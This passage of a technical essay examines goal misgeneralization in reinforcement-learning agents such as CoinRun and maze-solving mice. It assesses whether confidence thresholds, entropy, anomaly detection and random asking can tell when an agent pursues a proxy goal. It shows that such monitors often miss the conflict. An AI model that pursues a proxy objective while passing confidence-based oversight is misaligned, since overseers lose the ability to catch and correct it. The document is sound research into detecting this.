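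In this model, a threshold fails to flag a conflict input only if the network ignores the intended feature or the proxy strongly dominates it. At a training confidence of 0.9999, the proxy must be at least 1.73 times as strong for a conflict input to pass the fixed threshold of 0.99. For one to pass the percentile threshold, the network must ignore the coin altogether. A linear model trained from zero never ignores it, because both weights start to grow at the first step. The network that Shah, Tamuly and colleagues trained on digits and vehicles did ignore a feature, so it belongs in the last row.

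The training method also matters, because the maximum-margin solution depends on how the size of the weights is measured. Ordinary gradient descent uses the square root of the sum of their squares. Soudry and colleagues note that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, in effect uses the sum of their absolute values. With these data, coordinate descent would put all the weight on the stronger feature, so the model would ignore the coin even with *a* = 1.1 and *b* = 1.

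The popular optimizer Adam has a different bias, which according to *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025) corresponds to measuring the weights by the largest one. That makes the two weights equal here, and with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 the confidence on a conflict input drops from 0.996 to 0.956, low enough to trigger the fixed threshold. Whether the threshold triggers can therefore depend on the optimizer, even when the training data is identical. Soudry and colleagues caution that results for adaptive methods such as Adam can be less predictable and may depend on the starting point and step size.

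### Policy gradients and the entropy bonus

Sharpening can also happen in agents that learn from rewards, such as CoinRun agents. Policy gradient methods adjust the weights to increase the expected reward directly. In the simplest case, the agent chooses once between two actions, with a reward of 1 for the better action and 0 for the other. If the agent chooses the better action with probability *p*, its expected reward is *p*. Raising that action's logit increases the expected reward at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), which is positive for every finite logit. Training therefore keeps making the agent more certain, just as it did with the loss. In the two-feature model, the weights also keep the same direction, so the formula for the conflict logit still holds.

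Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method. PPO usually includes an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. Brown and Young analyze a simplified objective of this kind, with *τ* as the weight of the bonus and *h* as the entropy of the choice:

$$J = p + \tau\,h(p)$$

If *m* is the logit of the better action, the slope of *J* with respect to *m* is (1 − *τm*)*p*(1 − *p*). The slope reaches zero at *m* = 1/*τ*, so the logit stops growing there.

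The bonus is often too small to prevent high confidence. Brown and Young's maze agents trained with a coefficient of 0.01, which in this simplified model would let the logit grow to 100. Rewards for single moves are usually smaller than 1, and if the better action earns only Δ more than the other, the logit stops at Δ/*τ*. With a coefficient of 0.01 and an advantage of 0.1, the logit stops at 10 and the confidence at 99.995%. With an advantage of 0.01, it stops at 1 and the confidence at 73%. Real PPO training is more complicated, since the agent makes many choices in a row and each affects the later ones, but the calculation shows that the bonus lowers confidence when the choice of action matters little for the training reward, and that it has no term for whether two objectives conflict.

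This also weakens the percentile threshold. In the two-feature model, all training inputs had the same confidence, but a real agent will often reach places where running and jumping work about equally well. If confidence is below 0.7 on a fifth of training steps because of such places, a threshold at the 20th percentile lies below 0.7, and even the conflict input with *a* = 1.1 and *b* = 1 passes it. The threshold then flags harmless hesitation and misses conflicts in which the proxy has only a slight advantage.

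### The FashionMNIST guessing game

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, ran an experiment in which an agent could notice when it was wrong. They turned FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images in ten categories, into a game in which the agent guesses an image's category. The game ends when the agent guesses correctly. Each wrong guess loses it 1 point, and it must guess again with the same image, up to 20 guesses in total. The agent trained on 10,000 images and then played with new ones.

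The experiment used DQN, a method that estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value. On a new image, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess until the game ended. Two other agents did as well as DQN on the training images and better on the new ones. One was a version of DQN that guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked through the categories from most to least likely. DQN lost 20 points when its first guess was wrong, while an agent that works through the ten categories can lose at most 9.

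Ghosh and colleagues argue that this isn't specific to DQN. Each training image has one correct category, so the policy that earns the most in training names it every time. Guessing something else after a mistake doesn't help on images where the agent makes no mistakes. They claim more generally that the optimal policy is always deterministic when the agent can observe everything relevant. That is slightly too strong, because choosing randomly between two equally good actions is also optimal. But the argument holds for the guessing game, where each image has only one best action.

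The best policy for new images is quite different. Ghosh and colleagues model the agent's situation as a game with hidden information. Chance first picks one of the category assignments that fit the training images, and the agent then has to act without seeing which one was picked. An agent with a memory should try the categories one after another. If the agent has no memory and there is no time limit, they show that the best policy is to pick each category with a probability proportional to the square root of its probability of being correct.

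Suppose an agent thinks an image is a shirt with probability 0.9 and a coat with probability 0.1. Under the square-root rule, it guesses "shirt" 75% of the time and "coat" 25%, and makes an average of 0.6 wrong guesses per game. An agent that always guesses "shirt" would never finish the 10% of games in which the image is a coat. The best policy here is less confident than the agent's beliefs, but the training reward does not teach the agent to be less confident.

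An entropy bonus does not reliably make a policy hesitate in unfamiliar situations. Ghosh and colleagues prove that policies trained with this kind of general-purpose randomness can do arbitrarily badly in new situations, because the right amount of randomness depends on what the agent doesn't know. For example, an agent solving mazes might do best to act decisively in familiar layouts and explore at random in unfamiliar ones. They instead propose training several linked policies on different samples of the training levels.

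The experiment has limits as evidence about goal misgeneralization. The agent erred by misreading images, so it had the right objective but lacked the skill. DQN also doesn't produce softmax probabilities, so there was no confidence score to test. The argument about training rewards still applies to CoinRun, and one of the proofs is closely connected to asking for help. Ghosh and colleagues imagine two equally likely worlds and three actions. One action earns a reward of 1 in the first world and -2 in the second, another does the reverse, and staying put earns 0 in both. An agent that can't tell the worlds apart and has no memory should stay put, although that is not the best action in either world. A policy trained to be optimal in one of the worlds would never learn to stay put.

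## What trained agents pursue in coin and maze games

In the two-feature model, a policy can ignore the intended objective, or it can follow the proxy while the intended objective still lowers its confidence. Experiments in small games show which of these outcomes real agents resemble, but most record where an agent goes, and few report the probabilities it assigns to its moves.

### The coin as a weak influence

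Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agents had no memory, so they chose each action from the current image alone. Agents trained with different random seeds had the same habit of running past a coin that had been moved.

The coin seems to have attracted the agents a little, even when it was at the end of every training level. They ended up at the wall without the coin less often than the agent that could not see it.

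Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory. They averaged results over ten training runs and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. The agents earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible, so they were probably hitting it only by accident. The algorithm, the network or the choice of measure could explain why one team found a slight attraction to the coin and the other found almost none.

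Neither result rules out hesitation. If seeing the coin lowered an agent's confidence in running right from 99% to 80% for a step or two, the agent would usually still run right and the average reward would barely change, but a monitor that flags confidence below 90% would still detect the drop.

### The permeable wall and the critic

Langosco and colleagues separated the two proxies, "reach the right-hand end" and "go to the tall wall", by building levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. An agent pursuing the wall should stop there or come back to it. The agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it reached it. If it had a 3% chance of stopping each time, the probability of 114 passes in a row would be about 3%. The policy's objective was therefore to move right.

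PPO trains an actor, which is the policy, together with a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses this estimate to measure whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. In these agents, the actor and critic shared the same image-processing layers. To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, although the researchers accept that the coin may have mattered somewhat.

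The critic and the actor had therefore learned different proxies. In a typical run through a permeable wall, the critic's value estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the actor kept the agent moving. Langosco and colleagues note that a mismatch like this could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation.

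Confidence thresholds use a score that comes only from the actor, so the action probabilities can show no conflict even when the actor and critic have incompatible estimates of what is worth reaching. Comparing the two would reveal that they treat the wall differently, but not that the coin was the intended goal, since neither had learned to value it much.

### Why a few randomized levels help

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at pursuing a moved coin, and that doing so in a larger share of levels helped more.

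The randomized levels shrink the version space. A policy that always runs to the right-hand end now misses the coin on some training levels, so only the policy that seeks the coin still fits the data. Two percent of 100,000 levels is about 2,000, far more than the single conflict case that Young's analysis gives as the rough minimum.

The two-feature model shows why such a small share can have a large effect. Suppose that in a fraction η of the training examples the wall and the coin are on opposite sides, and the correct action is to go to the coin. The ordinary examples soon almost stop pulling on the weights, but a conflict example that the policy gets wrong keeps pulling at nearly full strength. With the logarithmic penalty, the coin's contribution to the logit eventually grows without limit, but the wall's contribution settles at

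$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$$

The wall's contribution is 1.95 when conflict examples make up 2% of the training data and 5.76 when they make up one in 100,000. The policy switches to the coin once the coin's contribution exceeds the wall's. Rarer conflict examples therefore need more training to take effect, but they eventually lead to the same objective. With a 2% share and a coin contribution of 8, the policy goes to the coin on a conflict input with 99.8% confidence. It is as confident as the wall-seeking policy, but its confidence is supported by the training data.

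Shah and colleagues needed even less variety in coin placement. An agent they trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level later collected coins placed anywhere. It may have learned to run right and grab any coin it meets, which fits the training levels and also works elsewhere because the agent starts at the far left and passes through most of the level.

### Corners, gems and keys

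An agent with the wrong goal is more likely to fail in a maze, because on its way to one corner it may never pass the place it was supposed to go. In the first maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent was a mouse looking for cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When they put the cheese at a random spot, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

They then varied the cheese's position during training within a square region at that corner, and gradually enlarged the region. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because heading straight for the corner no longer earned the full reward. But "go to the corner region, then look for cheese" still did well on every training maze. Varying the cheese's position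 had removed the simplest proxy from the version space, but this more complicated one still nearly fit the training data.

Another experiment removed position as a cue by training an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. The agent then faced mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 runs, excluding mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. It also occasionally got stuck in a corner. Whether choosing the gem counts as misgeneralization depends on what the designers intended, since "reach yellow things" and "reach lines" describe the training task equally well.

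In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent took detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

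In training, an agent that collected keys and never opened a chest would earn nothing, so the reward clearly favors chests. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. That objective does well when keys are scarce, and keys also give the agent a target more often than chests do. The experiment shows that a proxy can drive much of an agent's behavior even if it fits the training reward imperfectly, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when the training data don't favor either goal.

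### A maze network that responds to both cheese and corner

The best evidence against full commitment comes from one of Langosco and colleagues' own networks. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a 3.5-million-parameter network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 5-by-5 squares. They focused on decision squares, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. From 10,000 random mazes, they kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region, and ran the network once in each.

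The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In the rest, it went to the corner or reached neither. A statistical model could predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese". The model used the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse was less likely to go for cheese that was farther away. Straight-line distance seemed to matter even after accounting for the number of steps, although only the steps should matter to an ideal maze solver. The researchers concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on context, and that seeing cheese nearby activates one of them.

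The researchers also looked inside the network and found that, at a layer about halfway through, 11 of the 128 channels (grids of numbers that the network computes from the image) tracked the position of the cheese. They then replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 values at that layer was often enough to send the mouse towards a location the researchers had chosen.

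*Localizing Goal Misgeneralization in a Maze Solving Policy*, a blog post about the same network, reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer correspond to a direction, such as "go up" or "go right". These directions lead to the cheese when it is in the top-right 5-by-5 region, but often lead to the corner when it is elsewhere. A network can thus represent the intended target in its middle layers but lose that information before it computes the action probabilities, so a confidence score computed at the output would not reflect it.

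Mini and colleagues tested that influence by subtracting the activity pattern that the cheese adds to the middle layer. In 100 mazes, this substantially lowered the probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square. The cheese was therefore affecting the output at many decision squares, and a threshold can detect the conflict only where the cheese has such an effect.

How much this counts against commitment depends on the training data. When the cheese could be anywhere in a 5-by-5 region, the mouse had to look for it, so the reward favored representing cheese. A rule such as "go to the cheese if it is near, and otherwise head for the corner" would fit the training mazes well and would also explain the effect of distance. A policy could follow that rule with complete confidence in every maze, and whether the rule counts as one objective or two depends partly on how we describe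 it. Networks trained with cheese only in the corner square, or within 2-by-2 squares of it, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 region. The corner-square network, which trained on a perfect tie between cheese and corner, looks much more committed to a single objective.

Shah and colleagues found another intermediate case in a grid game with apples, shields and monsters. Agents gained 1 point for an apple, lost 1 point for colliding with a monster, and got nothing for a shield, which destroyed a monster on contact. One group trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, so agents could do well either by always preferring shields or by preferring them only while monsters remained. In 200-step games, where these agents often destroyed all the monsters, their behavior fell between these two preferences. They kept collecting shields after the monsters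 were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100-step games behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps, because their training had included play after the monsters were gone.

### Coherent but graded preferences

Brown and Young have the broadest data on what agents do when training doesn't settle which object to pursue. They trained 298 agents to find a particular object, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents later learned to find a second object, and some trained with a distractor that earned no reward. Brown and Young then tested each agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, which included one color and two shapes the agent had never seen. For each pair, they ran the agent through 100 mazes and counted how often it reached each object first or ran out of time.

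To test whether the choices were coherent, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent using the Elo system from chess, in which the gap between two scores determines the odds that one object is chosen over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. They predicted the preferred object correctly 89.73% of the time, excluding near-ties, where the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points.

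Coherent preferences can still be weak. Suppose an agent chooses A over B in 60% of mazes and B over C in 60%. Those are odds of 1.5 to 1, so the Elo system predicts odds of 2.25 to 1 for A over C, or 69%. An agent that matched this prediction would be perfectly coherent, and its scores would correctly identify the preferred object in each pair, but it would still take the other object in 31% to 40% of mazes, depending on the pair.

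The agents' preferences were also a matter of degree. Ignoring runs in which the agent reached neither object, Brown and Young report that choices differed from an even split by 0.21 on average, which implies that agents chose the preferred object about 71% of the time. This average includes near-ties and many pairs in which neither object resembled the agent's training goal, so preferences involving the training goal may well be stronger. The typical object also had a negative score, meaning that agents ran out of time more often than they reached it, which falls short of skillfully pursuing the wrong goal.

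Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, using the entropy-bonus objective described earlier. Fitting it to all 298 agents at once gave a bonus weight *τ* of 0.698. In the model, the logit for reaching the training goal stops growing at 1/0.698, or 1.43, which is a probability of 81%. The agents were trained with an entropy coefficient of 0.01, so the fitted value describes how moderate their test behavior looked and does not measure their action probabilities.

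An agent can also keep several objectives from earlier training. One agent learned to find a blue diamond and then a red cross. After the second stage, it valued crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. The behavior of such an agent depends on which features a maze contains.

On average, shape influenced the choices of Brown and Young's agents more than color did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent followed color, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. These results are compatible because the preference depended on the specific colors and shapes. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so any one agent's preference could be partly due to chance.

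### Decisive behavior and confident actions

An agent's route is an imperfect guide to its confidence, because small preferences add up over many steps. Imagine a corridor with a gem five steps to the left and a line five steps to the right. The agent has no memory, and at each step it moves left with probability *p* and right otherwise. The chance that it reaches the gem first is

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^5}$$

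| Confidence at each step | Runs that reach the gem first |
|---|---|
| 55% | 73% |
| 60% | 88% |
| 70% | 98.6% |
| 90% | 99.998% |

A policy with only 60% confidence would therefore reach the gem about as often as Langosco and colleagues' agent did, even though a confidence threshold of 0.9 would flag it at every step. The permeable wall is ambiguous in the same way, since an agent that moved right 70% of the time would also get through nearly every time if it had long enough. Counting which object the agent reached would not reveal the difference, but watching it move would, because the less confident agent would keep turning back.

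An agent's success rate across many mazes doesn't show how confident it was in each one. Mini and colleagues' mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of mazes. It could have had about a 71% chance of heading for the cheese at each decision square, or it could have been nearly certain to head for the cheese in most mazes and for the corner in others. The distances predicted its choice fairly well, which suggests that much of the variation was between mazes. But the mouse ran each maze only once, so these counts can't show how much of the remaining variation was chance. Brown and Young's 71% has the same limitation, because their 100 runs for each pair took place in 100 different mazes.

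*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the original blog post about the mouse, warns that sampling runs from the policy "adds a lot of noise". The post instead uses an arrow in every square of the maze to show which way the action probabilities point. The arrows can show that a policy is unsure at the decision squares even though its overall route looks purposeful.

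## Confidence thresholds tested on a CoinRun agent

An agent's route may not show how sure it was of each step, so testing confidence thresholds requires measuring the action probabilities while the agent plays. Trinh and colleagues did this on CoinRun levels with a moved coin, and let the agent ask an expert for help. The thresholds did trigger requests for help, contrary to the strong form of the claim that misgeneralizing agents act confidently. But most requests came after the agent had run past the coin, and asking at random times worked better.

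### The agent and its expert

Trinh and colleagues trained two agents with PPO. The weak agent trained on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right-hand end. The expert trained on levels with a moved coin and stood in for a supervisor who knows how to play such levels. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever its confidence score crossed a cutoff, the expert chose the action for that step.

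They tried five scores. Two are the probability and the logit of the most likely action. Two more are the probability and the logit of the action the weak agent sampled, which can be different because the agent draws each action at random according to its probabilities. For example, a policy that gives "right" 90% does something else on a tenth of its steps. The fifth score is the entropy of the whole distribution, where a high value triggers the request.

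The five scores can disagree, since adding the same amount to every logit raises the highest logit but leaves confidence unchanged. However, they showed no significant difference in performance. The cutoffs were percentiles of the scores the weak agent produced on ordinary levels.

The researchers did not deduct reward when the agent asked for help, because the cost of a supervisor's time varies so much between applications. Instead, they compared how much reward each method earned when it asked for help on the same share of steps. A method that asks on every step would do as well as the expert, so methods can only be compared fairly when they ask equally often.

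### How often the thresholds fired

A cutoff at the *p*-th percentile led to requests on very nearly *p*% of steps in levels with moved coins, about the same share as on ordinary levels. Moving the coin had therefore barely changed the overall distribution of scores, and a designer who watched only the request rate would have seen nothing unusual.

The request rate is a coarse measure of whether the agent detects the conflict, though, because the two objectives require different actions only briefly. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and the coin and the wall require different actions on five of them. A cutoff that triggers a request on all five of those steps and on 20% of the others would produce 24 requests, compared with 20 if it triggered on 20% of all steps. Since even perfect detection would barely change the total, it matters more where the requests occur.

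### Where the agent asked

Trinh and colleagues found that the agent asked for help most often at the far right wall, where the coin had been during training. It rarely asked when it reached the coin in the middle of a level. They suggest that the agent starts asking repeatedly only at the wall, when it detects that there is no coin and the level isn't ending as expected. They consider this far from ideal, since asking is meant to prevent the mistake.

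The agent's confidence could drop at the wall because the view is unfamiliar, even if the agent has no expectation about the coin. In training, the coin sat next to the wall and touching the coin ended the level, so the agent never spent time pressed against the wall with nothing left to collect. Training therefore didn't teach the policy to favor particular actions there.

The agent may also have been unsure near the end of ordinary levels. Once the coin is within easy reach, running right and jumping right may both collect it, and an entropy bonus favors splitting the probability between them. If so, the agent's low confidence at the wall carried over from training and has little to do with the missing coin. This would also explain why the overall rate stayed so close to *p*%. Mapping where the requests occur on ordinary levels would test this idea, and adding a coin to the same frames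 at the wall would show whether the missing coin matters.

If a disproportionate share of requests occurs at the wall, there must be fewer in the rest of the level, because the overall rate is fixed at 20%. In a hypothetical case where 30% of steps are at the wall and the cutoff triggers a request on half of them, it can trigger one on only about 7% of the other steps, which include every step where the coin is still ahead.

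### Several good actions

Entropy is a poor measure of uncertainty about goals, even when a policy isn't overconfident, because the policy may split its probability between equally good actions. For example, three of the actions in a nine-action version of CoinRun do nothing. An agent that is certain it should wait for an enemy to pass has no reason to prefer one of these three, so it may give each a probability of one third. Its confidence is then only 33% and its entropy is 1.58 bits. Now suppose the agent is running past a moved coin and gives "right" a probability of 97% and each idle action 1%. Its entropy is only 0.24 bits. With an entropy cutoff between these values, the agent would call the supervisor while waiting for the enemy but not while running past the coin.

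The entropy splits into two parts. If *A* is the action and *E* is its effect in the game, then

$$H(A) = H(E) + H(A\mid E)$$

The first term is uncertainty about what the character will do, and the second is uncertainty about which of several equivalent actions will produce that behavior. For the waiting agent, the first term is zero and the second is the full 1.58 bits. A designer could remove the second term by adding up the probabilities of actions with the same effect. That would reduce the false alarms, but it wouldn't raise the entropy beside the coin, where the policy puts nearly all its probability on one effect.

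The same problem exists on a larger scale. An agent may split its probability between two equally good routes around an obstacle, although both lead to the wall. Grouping actions by their immediate effect would not help, because the designer would have to know which differences matter for the objective.

### Random requests as a baseline

The weak agent earned more reward when it used any of the five scores to request help than when it had no help, even at cutoffs that led to very few requests. Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence that asking for help can mitigate goal misgeneralization. But each request lets a more capable expert act for one step, and the expert may prevent a fall or a collision that has nothing to do with the coin. The improvement over an agent without help is therefore weak evidence that the scores identify good moments to ask.

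To isolate the value of timing, the researchers also had the agent ask with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of what was on the screen. At equal rates of asking, this random rule did significantly better than all five scores. An uninformative score should have matched the random rule, so the action probabilities led the agent to ask at worse moments than chance would have.

The researchers suspect that random requests do better because more of them come early, when the expert can still guide the character to the coin. For example, suppose that the expert can secure the coin by acting on any one of five steps as the character approaches it. An agent that asks at random on 20% of steps gets help in time with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If an agent using a confidence threshold asks equally often overall but has only a 2% chance of asking at each of these five steps, the probability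 is 10%.

Later requests help less, partly because the expert controls only one step at a time. Suppose the character starts at the wall, the expert always moves it one step left, and the weak agent always moves it one step right. If a fifth of the steps go to the expert at random, the character needs an average of 135 steps to get three steps from the wall and 2,265 to get five steps away, and a level ends after 1,000. Thresholds that repeatedly trigger requests at the wall would do better than random requests at first. But once the character is far enough away for the view to look ordinary, the weak agent becomes confident again and runs back.

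### Anomaly detection with Deep SVDD

Because the action probabilities helped so little, Trinh and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar scenes directly with Deep SVDD, an anomaly detection method. It trains a network to map ordinary inputs to points inside the smallest possible sphere. A new input's anomaly score is the distance from its point to the sphere's center, and the agent asks for help when that score is above a percentile of the scores from ordinary levels.

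One version received the raw image, and the other received the weak agent's features, which are the numbers in the last layer before the output. The researchers expected both versions to give higher scores to images with a coin in the middle of a level, a placement that never occurred in training.

The version with raw images did barely better than the action scores. Trinh and colleagues point out that the coin takes up few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. A 5-by-5-pixel coin, for example, would cover 0.6% of a 64-by-64 image. The coin and the ground it sits on are also familiar. Only their combination is new, and the many harmless differences between levels can easily obscure it.

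The version with the agent's features clearly did better than the action scores, but only about as well as asking at random. It spread its requests throughout the level, like the random rule, and the researchers found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin. Its advantage over the action scores may therefore come entirely from asking before the agent reached the wall. Without the random baseline, it would have looked like a successful detector of misplaced coins.

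### Two helpers trained on the test levels

To find out how much better an asking rule could be, Trinh and colleagues used PPO to train two more policies, which they call skylines, on levels with moved coins. At each step, a skyline chooses whether the weak agent or the expert acts. Because the skylines were trained on the reward, they could learn that the coin matters, which the thresholds could not. They serve only as a measure of what is possible, since a designer who had such levels in advance could simply train the agent on them.

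One helper saw the image and the other saw the weak agent's features. Both did far better than every other method, including the random rule. They also outscored the expert playing alone on the kind of level it had trained on. This is possible because the expert is imperfect and a helper can combine the strengths of two agents.

| Helper's input | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent | Typical occasion |
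|---|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% of steps | 0% | Coin in the middle of the level |
| Weak agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% | Ledges |

The image therefore contains enough information to time the requests well. The helper that saw it asked only when the coin was present and otherwise left the weak agent alone.

The helper that saw the agent's features succeeded in another way, by asking for help near ledges, where the expert could decide whether to jump and how far. Trinh and colleagues confirmed that the coin was on a ledge in a sizable share of its training data, so help at ledges often led to the coin even if the helper couldn't tell where the coin was. They conclude that the weak agent's features do not capture the coin's existence, and that no rule for when to ask for help can do well if it is built on those features without further training signals.

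### Whether the network represents the coin

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A helper can ignore information in its input, particularly if a rule about ledges is easier to learn and earns nearly as much reward. The percentages also fit the ledge explanation a little poorly. If coins are often on ledges and the helper asks for help at ledges, one might expect more requests when the coin is present, but there were fewer than half as many. The parts of a level without the coin may have more ledges. A more direct test would be to train a probe, a small classifier, to tell from the features alone whether a coin is in view.

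Other CoinRun networks do respond to coins. One was trained with PPO for about 2 billion steps on the original version of the game, where the coin is also at the end of every level. A feature in the third of its five convolutional layers responds strongly to coins, and coins tend to raise the network's estimate of its chance of success. A yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, once briefly raised that estimate from 95% to 98%, apparently because the network responded to it as if it were a coin. In this network, the value estimate and the action logits come from the same last hidden layer, so some information about the coin must reach that layer.

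This rules out the general claim that PPO can't represent a coin that is always at the end of the level. Trinh and colleagues may still be right about their own agent, because the two networks were trained differently and on different versions of the game. The coin's effect may also be small, as it was for Langosco and colleagues' critic, whose estimates hardly changed when the coin was visible.

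For a confidence threshold, a represented coin is not enough. The network computes each action's logit by multiplying the features *φ* by a set of weights *w*ᵢ for that action and adding up the results. If the coin changes the features by *d*, it changes the logit by

$$\Delta z_i = w_i\cdot d$$

If this change is the same for every action, the probabilities don't change. A probe could then detect the coin perfectly even though the confidence score stayed the same. Deep SVDD could in principle detect the change in the features, but only if it were large compared with the ordinary variation between levels.

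The agent rarely makes requests beside the coin. This could be because the network ignores the intended feature, as in one case of the two-feature model, or because the coin lowers its confidence slightly, but not below cutoffs set to allow for harmless hesitation elsewhere. Comparing the action probabilities on pairs of images that differ only in the coin would distinguish these explanations.

Trinh and colleagues conclude more broadly that PPO fails to capture parts of the world that aren't immediately relevant to reward, and that rules for when an agent asks for help must suit its training algorithm. The first claim is reasonable for their agent, but the second goes beyond what an experiment with one algorithm can show. Shah and colleagues' agents, which were trained with V-MPO, were also nearly indifferent to the coin.

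### The same methods on other tasks

A broader comparison suggests that the difficulty isn't limited to moved coins. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) introduced YRC-Bench, a benchmark for methods that decide when an agent should hand control to an expert and when it should take it back. The benchmark covers 19 environments: 3 grid worlds, 11 Procgen games and 5 robot manipulation tasks. The researchers compared 23 methods and trained or tuned more than 2,600 policies for when to ask the expert.

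For each step the expert controls, the benchmark subtracts a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step from the agent's reward, so an agent that always asks for help ends up with about zero at α = 1. The overall score combines the results for several values of α because different users will value the expert's time differently.

The agent can't practice with the expert beforehand, so the designer has to choose a cutoff without seeing the test conditions. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the setup on the training tasks, using the fully trained agent as the expert and an undertrained copy as the agent that needs help, and keep the cutoff that works best. In most environments, selecting the policy under the real test conditions would have improved the result very little. CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions, so the cutoff chosen there might be poor even if the score is useful.

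No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random with a tuned probability beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. Scores based on the agent's logits significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, but Deep SVDD did slightly better in Trinh and colleagues' experiment, so neither kind of score seems reliably better.

Danesh and colleagues also trained policies on the test tasks, much like the skylines. In 15 of the 19 environments, these policies did better when their input included the raw observation than when it included only the agent's hidden features or action probabilities. The researchers infer that an agent trained only to do a task by itself doesn't acquire uncertainty information that is both useful and easy to extract. This supports the worry about relying on the agent's own features, but it doesn't show which objects those features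 leave out.

YRC-Bench is weaker evidence about goal misgeneralization itself. Its CoinRun test changes the difficulty of the levels, not the position of the coin, so an agent needs help mainly because it lacks skill. Asking for help at random remained competitive across the benchmark. Confidence might work better when an agent lacks skill, because the agent has reason to hesitate at a jump it can't make, so this finding makes the result with moved coins less surprising.

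### Letting the expert keep control

The thresholds may have performed poorly partly because each request gave the expert control for only one step. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes a follow-up by Czempin and others, then under submission, in which a request gives the expert control for the rest of the level. Plaut co-wrote both studies, and the change reflects his interest in high-stakes uses, where a supervisor should take over whenever there is substantial uncertainty.

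Two simple rules did best in the follow-up. One was the ordinary confidence threshold, which calls the expert when the probability of the most likely action is too low. The other calls the expert with a fixed probability at every step, like the random baseline in the earlier experiment. Deep SVDD and an ensemble-based method did not beat a new baseline that randomly chooses at the start of each level whether to call the expert.

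With this baseline, the agent calls the expert at the start of a fraction *p* of levels, and the average reward rises linearly with *p*. If the weak agent earns *N* on average and the expert earns *M*, the average reward is (1 − *p*)*N* + *pM*. A method beats this line only if it calls the expert on the levels where help makes the most difference.

The rule with a fixed probability per step manages this because the chance that the agent has asked for help grows with elapsed time. Suppose the agent asks with a probability of 0.5% at each step. On a level that it would finish in 60 steps, the expert takes control in 26% of runs. If the agent would otherwise stay stuck at the wall until the 1,000-step limit, the expert takes control in 99% of runs. Something has usually gone wrong in long runs, so the rule tends to bring in the expert when the agent is failing, without using any information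 from the screen.

The new handover probably also explains why the confidence threshold does better than before. The expert can now walk all the way back to the coin after a request at the wall, so a late request only causes a delay. The score itself may be no more sensitive to the coin than it was.

Plaut acknowledges that the gains were moderate at best. The average rewards in the follow-up all lie between about 8 and 10 out of 10, so even without help, the weak agent gets a moved coin in about four levels out of five, presumably often by running into it. This leaves few failures for any method to catch. Plaut suggests that anomaly detectors struggle because research on them usually involves more obvious changes than a small yellow object in a new place.

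### A narrower claim

Percentile confidence thresholds fired on the expected share of the CoinRun agent's steps, and the agent's confidence often fell at the wall. The prediction that confidence thresholds never fire on a misgeneralizing agent is therefore false, and the agent did not pursue the wall with complete confidence from start to finish.

The results better fit a narrower prediction that confidence need not fall at the steps where the objectives require different actions. Confidence falls where training left several actions about equally good, or where the view is unfamiliar in a way that affects the logits. Either can happen before the agent reaches the coin, beside it or long after passing it. It would count against this prediction if another agent, trained on objectives that always agreed during training, reliably became unsure as it approached a moved coin.

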